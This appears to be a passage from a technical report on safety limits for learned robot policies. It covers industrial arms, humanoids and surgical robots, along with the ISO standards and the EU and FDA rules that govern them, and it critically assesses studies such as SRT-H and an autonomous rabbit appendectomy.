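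The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, allows robots and people to share a workspace under certain conditions. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes how the standard's 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. The standard has two main methods of protecting people. One stops the robot before anyone can touch it, and the other allows contact but limits its force.

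### Keeping a protective distance

The first method, *speed and separation monitoring*, uses a formula for the smallest permitted distance between the person and the robot:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, stopping after another 0.4 seconds.

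| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
| S_r | Distance the arm moves while the controls react | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the arm moves while braking | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.08 m |
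| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Protective distance | 1.40 m |

More than half of the 1.40-metre distance comes from the person's movement. None of the terms depends on the policy, but the distance would be too short if the person ran at 3.2 metres per second.

The same arm would need to be 2.74 metres from a person when moving at 2 metres per second, and 0.66 metres away at 0.25 metres per second. The controls can therefore slow the arm as a person approaches instead of stopping it at a fixed line. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the formula to give the highest safe speed at the current distance. With the figures above, the arm could move at 0.62 metres per second when the person is one metre away.

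The method can still stop the robot more often than necessary. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) attributes some of these unnecessary stops to the assumption that people move at a constant speed, and proposes also using their measured acceleration. This lets the robot respond to a person who is slowing down, but safety then also depends on measuring acceleration correctly.

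### Limiting the force of contact

The second method, *power and force limiting*, is meant for tasks where people and robots may touch. The standard distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, where the robot traps part of the body, from *transient* contact, where it strikes somebody who can recoil. An annex lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on the onset of pain. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annex is formally only informative, but the main text refers to it and requires integrators, the firms that install the robot, to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

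The same force does more damage through a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons gives a pressure of 25 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a 4-square-centimetre pad, but 1,000 through an edge with an area of 0.1 square centimetres. A gripper that passes a safety test when empty can therefore become dangerous when it picks up a piece of sheet metal.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) collects energy limits for different shapes. The limits for sharp shapes come from injury studies and assume that human skin behaves like the animal tissue tested.

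| Body part | Blunt, clamped | Edge, clamped | Edge, free to recoil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J |

Kinetic energy is ½mv². If 5 kilograms of the arm's mass act on the contact, the arm may clamp a hand at up to 0.44 metres per second with a blunt surface, but only 0.09 with an edge. The standard also offers a simpler option that treats contact as safe below 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, the 5 kilograms have 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, which is below the blunt limit for a hand but above the limit for a face and nearly eight times the limit for an edge. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues conclude that this option doesn't guarantee safety for heavy robots or sharp tools.

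The sharpness of the held object matters more for learned policies because they are useful for handling varied objects. An integrator can measure the contact force of one gripper holding one known part. If the policy can pick up anything on the bench, the integrator has to set the force limit for the sharpest object or use something other than the policy to identify what the robot is holding.

### Learned policies behind a separation limit

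Thumm and Althoff (2022) tested the first method on a learned policy in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. A simulated six-joint arm stood on a workbench, and a recorded human figure walked up to the bench and used a wrench. The policy learned by trial and error, not from demonstrations, and chose a new target for the joints five times a second. A safety filter checked the motion 250 times a second. Like the stricter version of PACS, it made the arm brake along its planned path in time to stop before anyone could reach it, assuming people move no faster than 2 metres per second.

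In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the filter, it hit the human figure in about 20 per cent of episodes. With the filter, it never hit the figure while moving. The arm reached the goal about 65 per cent of the time with or without the filter. In about 10 per cent of the filtered episodes, the figure walked into the stationary arm, which the method permits. Most of the other failures were timeouts, often because the figure was blocking the goal.

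In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path. The unfiltered policy collided in almost every episode early in training and in about 25 per cent later on. It never learned to get round the person, and a large penalty for collisions didn't help. The filtered policy did learn to get round them, probably because collisions no longer cut its practice short.

The absence of collisions follows from the filter's calculations, which assume that the system measures the person's position within a known error. The study used one recording with small random changes to its position and timing, so it is weaker evidence of how the policy would perform among different workers. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) later built six tasks with a similar filter in *Human-Robot Gym*. Rewarding the policy for imitating an expert's actions helped it learn, and it could outperform the expert.

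### How much work the limits cost

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues compared a robot arm's productivity under different limits. They recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws and doing similar jobs within reach of a stationary arm, then simulated how far the arm would have moved along a pick-and-place path under each limit. The path was fixed rather than learned, but the limits would slow a learned policy in the same way.

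| Limit | Work done compared with no limit | Guaranteed safe under the study's assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit energy by body part and type of contact | 92.6% | Yes |

The last method, SARA shield, calculates whether the arm could trap somebody or only bump into them, and applies the stricter energy limits only where it could trap them. The fixed stopping zone did badly partly because the participants worked inside it nearly all the time. In a real workspace, the arm achieved 94 per cent of its unrestricted progress with SARA shield and 56 per cent when it had to stop before contact.

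The researchers also measured contact forces with a device that imitates different parts of the body. None of the clamping tests exceeded its limit. However, the guarantee assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. The system also relied on motion tracking, which a factory would have to replace with sensors reliable enough for a safety function.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, by Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at the Korean company Neuromeka, describes a trial on a working production line. Two arms, operating without a fence, inserted and soldered the power cables of electric motors. Fixed programs handled the predictable steps, and learned controllers handled the rest. The cable-insertion controller trained on 180 demonstrations and five corrections collected with DAgger, less than 20 minutes of data. A laser scanner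 monitored the surroundings, and the arms slowed when someone entered an outer zone and stopped when someone entered an inner one.

The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Each took 159 seconds without interruptions, compared with 141 seconds for an experienced worker. Averaged over the whole run, each motor took about 172 seconds, so pauses for safety and other reasons added roughly 8 per cent. This delay is small, but a worker had to approach only every 12 to 15 minutes.

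Neuromeka's five-hour trial was far too short to measure an injury rate. A neural network interpreted the scanner's data, so the protection itself depended partly on learning. The trial shows that learned controllers can do useful work next to people, but it doesn't show that the safety monitor is as reliable as a certified stop must be.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models could make factory robots much more flexible, because a worker could assign a new task in words. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the conflict between this flexibility and the need for predictable, certified behaviour as one of the main barriers to using the models in industry. A model that misunderstands an instruction could move an arm into a worker's space.

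In 2026 tests, robots controlled by these models often hit obstacles, and filters made collisions less common. The table shows the share of attempts in which the robot hit an obstacle.

| Study and test | Without filter | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal, simulated arm, moving object | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Agarwal, physical arm, 16 attempts each | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| *VLA-Stem*, physical arm, several settings | 73–100% | 20–40% |
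| *Verifiable Foundation Models*, physical robot, 18 attempts | 27.8% | 0% |

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses control barrier functions to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm away from an object. The filter raised the share of simulated attempts that succeeded without a collision from 29 to 50 per cent. *VLA-Stem* (2026) adds a second learned policy that steers round obstacles. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports the same 61 per cent success rate with and without its filter. It also reports no collisions in 18 attempts, which is encouraging but consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent.

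These tests measured contact with obstacles, not with people, and the filters fall far short of the standard's requirements. Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. If the filter can't find a safe command, it carries out the model's original one, whereas a certified system would stop. The simulated objects moved at 50 millimetres per second, about a thirtieth of walking speed. The filter updates the object's position every quarter of a second, and a person could walk 40 centimetres between updates.

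A robot trained on safe demonstrations still needs a safety filter. *CarryOn* (2026) found that after such training, a model still broke a safety limit in 52.6 per cent of simulated attempts. On a physical arm whose training included no obstacles, adding a filter increased contact-free completions from 0 to 20 out of 20. But in simulation with another model, OpenVLA-OFT, the filter cut violations to 17.2 per cent of attempts, and only 14.8 per cent succeeded without a violation. In the other 68 per cent, the robot stayed within its limits but failed the task.

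Covariate shift, which PACS was designed to avoid, may explain some of these failures. *VLSA* (2025) describes an arm that rose to avoid an obstacle and then behaved erratically because the model's training data included few views of the scene from that height. Developers can add demonstrations that start from such positions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) uses diverse demonstrations to prepare models for a filter's interventions.

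### Dangerous work at a safe distance

Separation and force limits apply to the robot's body, but a robot can also hurt people with what it carries. A 5-kilogram part that falls one metre lands with 49 joules of energy, a hundred times the limit for blunt contact with a hand. Stopping the arm doesn't protect a worker underneath if the policy has produced a bad grip. Engineers need a gripper that holds on when the power fails, a check on the grip before lifting, or a rule against carrying loads over people.

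A robot can also do harm by making something dangerous. Suppose it learns to assemble car brakes from a worker who sometimes leaves a bolt loose. The robot could copy this mistake, and someone could die on the road months later, even if the robot kept a safe distance from everyone in the factory and its arm stayed within a speed limit.

Neuromeka's trial included a harmless version of this problem. In two of the 324 cable operations, the software classified the cable as fully inserted before it was, and the cable later came loose. A 99.4 per cent success rate is impressive for a learned controller, but a robot with that success rate fitting four safety-critical bolts to each car would leave a fault in about one car in 40.

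Factories already have ways to catch such faults, because human workers cause them too. A tool can record the torque on each bolt, and a test at the end of the line can apply the brakes. These checks need to be independent of the policy and of the demonstrations it learned from. If a network learns what a finished brake looks like from the same worker's examples, it may accept the same loose bolt.

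### Why humanoids are harder to stop

Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe but would make a humanoid robot fall. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 600 joules when it topples, hundreds of times the limits for contact with the chest. It can also land on someone standing more than a metre and a half away, so its protective distance would have to allow for a fall.

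Keeping the robot upright instead requires its motors, sensors and software to work continuously, so the balance controller becomes part of the safety system. If that controller is a learned policy, engineers can no longer separate the learned part from the part that protects people. A robot could crouch or sit before losing power, but this takes time and a working controller.

Some workplaces already use robots that move around and balance actively, but existing standards don't deal with them. A study of humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. According to the proposal to ISO for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for service robots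 doesn't apply to factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that balance actively on legs, wheels or other supports. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), Novanta, a components maker taking part in the work, describes a three-year schedule starting in July 2025, which would put publication in about mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change its requirements.

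### European rules for safety functions that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess six categories of machinery, which the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises. Two of them involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in.

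These categories cover the system that protects people, not every learned system in the machine. They would probably not cover a policy that learned from demonstrations to insert cables if a conventional scanner and safety controller stopped the arm, but they could cover a network that detects people and triggers the stop. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", however. A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but a manufacturer could argue that one whose parameters are fixed before sale does not.

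Other rules apply more widely:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
- Such a machine must allow recording of its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
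- The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops in ways the manufacturer intended.

A robot that learns from its own practice, as with RECAP, could therefore learn to fold boxes faster but not to shorten its protective distance. The regulation also covers some hazards that separation and force limits don't address, including falling objects and sharp edges on the machine.

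The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) means that machinery no longer falls directly under the detailed requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives the amendment's wording and confirms that the Machinery Regulation still starts to apply in January 2027.

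Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that the change temporarily leaves machinery without AI-specific duties, such as those on data quality. This gap matters for person detectors because their mistakes depend heavily on their training data. But the AI Act's own high-risk rules start on the same date in August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Workers therefore lose protection only if the Commission is late or its requirements are weaker. Until then, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out, the general safety requirements for machinery still apply in full, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

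## Surgical robots

A factory robot can protect people by keeping its distance, but a surgical robot has to grip, pull and cut the patient. Limits on speed and force still help, but they don't prevent the robot from cutting the wrong duct or vessel. In today's hospitals, surgeons nearly always decide what to cut.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers often grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, by analogy with driving automation, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains.

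| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement | Remote-controlled instruments |
| 1, assistance | The surgeon moves the tool, and the robot steadies or restricts it | A bone saw that stops at a planned boundary |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task, and the robot performs it | Placing a row of stitches |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, and the surgeon approves and supervises it | Milling bone to an approved plan |
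| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes decisions during the operation while a surgeon supervises | Research systems |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot operates without supervision | None |

MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports that 86 per cent of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2015 and 2023 were at autonomy level 1, 6 per cent were at level 3 and none were higher. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. The difference is mostly in labelling, because the first source's scale starts at 1.

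Some learned functions are already on the market. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in view. If Maestro makes a mistake, the surgeon briefly loses the view, whereas a robot that chooses where to cut could injure the patient in the same time. Levels of autonomy describe who makes the decisions, so they are a poor guide to how much harm a wrong decision can do.

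### Why surgery is hard to learn from people

Surgeons can't repeat an operation just to produce training data. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the shortage of demonstrations to ethical and regulatory limits and the cost of operating-room time. Recorded complications are even scarcer. If surgeons seriously injure a bile duct in one out of 300 gallbladder removals, a dataset of 34 operations would have about an 11 per cent chance of containing such an injury, and collecting 100 examples would take about 30,000 operations.

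A recording can also look normal when the operation went badly, because a leak from a poorly placed clip may take days to cause symptoms. Unless somebody links the recording to the patient's later records, the policy learns to copy the poor placement.

Anatomy varies between patients. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts a small duct and a small artery. In some people, the much larger artery that supplies the right side of the liver loops up next to the gallbladder, where the surgeon expects the small one. A policy trained only on the usual arrangement may treat the large artery as the one to cut.

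Tissue also changes shape when the robot touches it. Pulling on the bowel moves the spot that the robot should grip next, so an error changes the scene as well as the instrument's position. Simulators reproduce these changes imperfectly. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes a policy that learned to stretch and cut tissue in simulation but sometimes caused entanglement and unwanted deformation in real tests.

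Surgeons disagree about technique. Suppose half of them pass an instrument 5 millimetres to the left of a vessel and half 5 millimetres to the right. A policy trained to minimise squared error across all their demonstrations will steer the instrument along the average path, which runs into the vessel. A diffusion policy can learn both routes and follow one, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about what counts as good work. Mazza and colleagues had three reviewers judge whether their robot had pulled the bowel tight enough, and settled each case by majority vote.

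In one experiment, a robot had to grip the piece of bowel a surgeon pointed to, wait, and then pull it straight. Two general vision-language-action models trained on 120 demonstrations in a model abdomen failed all 20 attempts. One often started pulling before it had a secure grip, and the other moved erratically and dangerously near the organs. A much smaller policy succeeded 10 times, and a version with a separate part for each phase of the task succeeded 17 times. Without further training, this version also succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts on pig bowel outside the body.

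### SRT-H

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally control by hand from a console, to clip and cut the duct and artery of a gallbladder. Their system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, divides the work between two policies:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body.
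2. It outputs the next task in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also outputs a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag for whether a correction is needed.
3. If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the corrective instruction. Otherwise it receives the task.
4. The low-level policy combines this instruction with the camera images and produces about two seconds of movement.

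People recorded about 17 hours of demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, reports about 16,000 labelled sequences, while the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists about 18,000 demonstrations.

Expert recordings contain few recoveries from mistakes, so in some of these demonstrations the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then recovered and finished the task. The team also refined the high-level policy with DAgger-style corrections.

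The robot then worked on eight gallbladders it had not trained on and completed all 17 steps on every one, though it made mistakes along the way. Once it aimed the clip applier at both tubes at the same time, and the high-level policy redirected it to one. At other times it overshot its target or missed the gallbladder, then tried again. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41 per cent longer.

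Eight successes in eight trials are still consistent with a high failure rate. The usual approximation of 3/n is too rough for so few trials, but the exact zero-failure formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31 per cent

as the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. Counting the 136 individual steps doesn't help. They give an upper bound of about 2.2 per cent per step, and a procedure with 17 such steps would again fail about 31 per cent of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 gallbladders without a failure.

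The high-level policy chose the right task 97 per cent of the time, the right flag 95 per cent and the right correction 70 per cent. It makes 100 decisions in a five-minute procedure, so about five flags would be wrong. Most wrong flags probably do little harm, because the policy decides again three seconds later. But that is too late if the scissors are already closing on the wrong tube. The recovery demonstrations teach the robot to try again after a missed grasp, but they can't teach it to undo a cut to a duct.

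The robot worked without human intervention in the sense that nobody corrected its movements, but people still loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse normally would. The gallbladders didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. In one test, the team added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well, but the dye didn't keep flowing and filling the view as blood from a cut artery would.

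### Appendectomies on live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues moved from separated organs to live animals, training a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms. The surgeon gave the demonstrations with ordinary hand-held instruments instead of a robot. A small device on each instrument's shaft recorded the instrument's angle, its depth and how far its jaws were open. This could make demonstrations much easier to collect, because surgeons perform most keyhole operations with instruments like these.

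In the first version of the device, the depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind the angle readings. When Yee and colleagues trained a policy without correcting this lag, the policy lifted the appendix in 19 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 81 per cent when they corrected it. The uncorrected policy still had a smaller error on held-out recordings than the corrected one.

Letting more of the image-processing network adapt to the surgical data had the same effect. The error on recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of runs in which an instrument strained too hard against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. Each design had only 16 runs, but the difference is large. Selecting a policy by how closely it copied the surgeon would have led a team to one of the most dangerous policies.

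Yee and colleagues trained the final policy on 135 minutes of demonstrations (849 in total) from four live rabbits, then tested it on four other rabbits in a single day. In each operation, the surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to select the phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cutting site or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any time. The electric cutting tool fired only if the policy's firing signal exceeded a threshold twice in a row, the jaws were closed, and the staff had armed the tool and released a separate lock.

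| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | – |
| Time the policy fired the cutting tool | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | – |
| Largest deviation at the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | – |

In the fourth rabbit, the left arm started in an awkward joint position. A safety check on the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy made any movement on the tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

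A patient depends on the whole system, including the handover, so the fourth rabbit counts as a failure here, though it would be fair to leave it out when judging the policy alone. One failure in four is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 75 per cent, and the policy's three completed operations are consistent with a rate of up to 63 per cent. The check worked as it should, and stopping was safe because nothing had been cut, but stopping ten seconds later could have left a half-cut appendix in the robot's grip.

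The surgeon had to supply the phase because the software could not identify it reliably. During the operations, a network that estimated the phase from the video agreed with the surgeon 24.6 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing among four phases. The network had learned from images taken with a different endoscope.

### Why practice on dead tissue added little

Yee and colleagues had also recorded 533 demonstrations on rabbit cadavers. They tested whether training a policy on these first would improve its performance on recordings from live animals. The table shows the policy's average error, where lower is better.

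| Live demonstrations used | No earlier training | Trained on cadavers first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.413 | 1.221 |
| 50% | 1.173 | 1.176 |
| 100% | 1.173 | 1.157 |

Cadaver training helped when live demonstrations were scarce, but the benefit had almost vanished once the policy had half of the live demonstrations. All six policies also passed the same checks on when to close the jaws and fire the cutting tool. A likely reason is that the policies learned only the general movements from cadavers, and a few hundred live demonstrations are enough to learn those too. Dead tissue doesn't bleed, and the surgeons had rehearsed the cut on it with a different tool and no electric current.

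Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must train on live tissue. Their evidence is too weak to establish this, because they never ran the cadaver-trained policies on live animals. They instead compared the policies by error on recordings, the measure that had misled them in the simulator. If live demonstrations are necessary, success on separated organs is weak evidence of how SRT-H would perform in a patient, and every new procedure will need demonstrations from living bodies.

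### Forbidden regions and force caps

Engineers can place limits around a surgical policy that don't depend on what it learned. A *virtual fixture* is a boundary or guide that exists only in software. One kind keeps the instrument on a chosen path, as a ruler guides a pencil. Another kind, the *forbidden region*, keeps it away from something it must not touch:

d(x) ≥ m

where d(x) is the distance from the instrument's tip to the protected structure and m is the margin. A control barrier function can enforce this by slowing the instrument as it gets closer.

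The margin has to cover every error in the measured distance, plus the distance the instrument travels before it stops. Suppose the map of the vessel is accurate to 1 millimetre and the tracking of the instrument to 0.5 millimetres. If the tissue may shift by 2 millimetres and the instrument travels 1 millimetre before it stops, the margin must be 4.5 millimetres. The robot then can't make a cut that the surgeon needs 4 millimetres away from the vessel. Forbidden regions work better for bone than for soft tissue, because bone keeps its shape and hardly moves once clamped.

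A force cap limits how hard the robot may push or pull. If tissue resists with 0.5 newtons for every millimetre of stretch, a cap of 2 newtons stops the robot after 4 millimetres. But inflamed tissue may tear at 1 newton, and a sensor outside the body also picks up friction where the instrument enters the body. A force cap does little to limit cutting, because sharp scissors and electric tools need hardly any force. Force sensing is reaching hospitals, mainly as information for the surgeon. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that the da Vinci 5 received European clearance for force feedback in September.

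### Limits for each phase

A movement that is harmless in one phase of an operation can be dangerous in the next. A surgeon injecting a drug beneath the retina may swing the needle freely while aiming outside the eye. Once the needle has entered, a sideways movement can tear tissue. You, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control*, therefore change the permitted actions as the procedure advances:

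- While aiming, the policy controls the needle's position and angle.
- During entry, the software fixes the line of the needle and sets all sideways and turning commands to zero, so the needle can only advance.
- During insertion, it also caps how far the needle may advance at each step. The cap tightens near the target, and the last 35 micrometres allow no forward movement at all.

The table gives averages over 1,500 simulated injections. A run counts as completed if the needle reaches the insertion phase along an accurate line without a serious violation.

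| Method | Completed | Ended within 35 micrometres | Serious violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.2% | 1.2% | 16.3% |
| DAgger-style correction | 12.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| Same corrected network, with phase limits | 90.5% | 64.8% | 0% |
| Full method | 94.3% | 64.4% | 0% |

The second and third rows use an identical network, so the improvement comes entirely from the limits and the way the software converts the network's output into movement. In both cases the network aimed well enough to begin entry in 90.5 per cent of runs. Small sideways errors then caused most of these runs to fail without the limits, while all of them were completed with the limits. The limits improved both safety and task performance because they removed movements that were unnecessary for the task, whereas filters often make a robot safer but worse at its task.

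The software also records how it arrived at each command. When You and colleagues recomputed all 96,350 commands in a separate test, they got exactly the same results. After an accident, investigators could use such a record to find out whether the network or a limit produced a movement.

These results are weak evidence about real eyes. The simulator did not include tissue, forces or tracking errors. Even so, almost 30 per cent of the full method's runs were completed but ended more than 35 micrometres from the target. The simulator also supplied the current phase to the software, whereas in the rabbit study a network identified the phase no better than chance. If the software wrongly classified the needle as still outside the eye, it would permit sideways movements inside the eye. Phase detection would therefore have to be as reliable as the limits that depend on it.

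### When the software misidentifies the anatomy

The common bile duct carries bile from the liver to the intestine and runs close to the small duct that the surgeon has to cut. Suppose engineers build a forbidden region around the common bile duct, and a network marks the two ducts on the camera image. If the network swaps them, the filter keeps the scissors away from the small duct and leaves the common bile duct unprotected. The filter's mathematical guarantee still holds, but only for the region the network marked.

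Suppose the network swaps the ducts in one operation out of 500. If the policy chooses its target from the same labels, it will cut the wrong duct in nearly all of those operations, so the injury rate is also about one in 500. A perfect filter doesn't change that figure. A separate check that catches nine swaps out of ten lowers the rate to about one in 5,000, provided the check doesn't fail on the same patients.

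A second network that looks at the same image would probably make the same mistake as the first, because inflammation or fat can hide the ducts from both. A different kind of measurement is better, such as imaging with a dye that makes bile ducts glow under near-infrared light. A surgeon could also confirm the target before the robot places a clip. SRT-H already pauses for people to load clips, so confirming the target then would add little time.

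### What the surgeon has to notice

A supervising surgeon has to check that the robot has the right structure and is in the right phase, and notice any bleeding or tearing outside the centre of the view. Agler warns that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. The rabbit robot's controller allowed speeds of up to 50 millimetres a second, so the instrument could travel 5 centimetres if the surgeon took one second to react. The policy fired its cutting tool for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds. If the surgeon took two seconds to recognise the wrong tissue and stop the robot, about half the burn would already be done.

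As with self-driving cars, errors get harder to notice as they become rarer, and a surgeon has less time and a narrower view than a driver. Agler also lists automation bias, in which clinicians defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and notes that they can gradually lose awareness of the patient's condition.

Some systems divide control between the surgeon and the robot according to how confident the robot is, an approach that *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes. This helps in unfamiliar situations, but not when the robot confidently mistakes the common bile duct for the smaller cystic duct.

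A better arrangement is for the robot to wait for the surgeon's approval before doing anything irreversible, so that the surgeon has as long as necessary to look. SRT-H suits this because its high-level policy puts the next task into words, which the surgeon can read and reject before the robot moves. Approval can still be wrong, as when a remote assistant told the Waymo car to pass a school bus. The low-level policy may also carry out a correct instruction badly, so the surgeon still needs a fast way to stop the movement.

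### Rules in the United States and Europe

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. All the surgical robots MedDeviceGuide counted were in Class II, the middle class. Makers bring most Class II devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Agler notes that adding autonomy can move a device into a class that requires premarket approval, for which its maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

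In September 2026, the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit. It covers delays between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of the instrument's position, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). The guidance applies to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision and excludes autonomous ones, although the FDA considers some of its advice relevant to them (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). It could be hard to decide whether the guidance covers something like the rabbit robot, which moved by itself while a surgeon supervised it and chose each phase.

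The FDA discussed the excluded systems at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop as a forum for manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience, which should help the agency weigh benefits against risks. The agenda included basic terminology, so the agency will probably not set specific requirements for autonomous surgery soon. Until it does, manufacturers would have to work out with the FDA, case by case, what evidence is enough.

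Updates to learned software have clearer rules. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their risks. The maker can then release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

For example, a plan for a gallbladder robot might allow retraining on images from a new endoscope if the new version makes no serious error on 300 recorded operations it hasn't trained on. Teaching the robot to remove an appendix would change its intended use and need a new application. Because the plan sets the test in advance, the maker can't choose an easier one after seeing the results. But passing a test on recordings doesn't show how the new policy will perform when it controls the instruments.

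In the European Union, an independent body must assess a surgical robot under the Medical Device Regulation before it goes on sale. The regulation has no separate category for autonomous surgery. One of its rules assigns the highest risk class to treatment devices whose built-in diagnosis largely determines how they treat the patient, such as automatic defibrillators. A robot that identifies a duct and then decides to cut it might fall under that rule. The AI Act has a provision similar to the American change plans. A change to a high-risk system that keeps learning doesn't require a new assessment if the maker set out the change in advance and the original assessment covered it.
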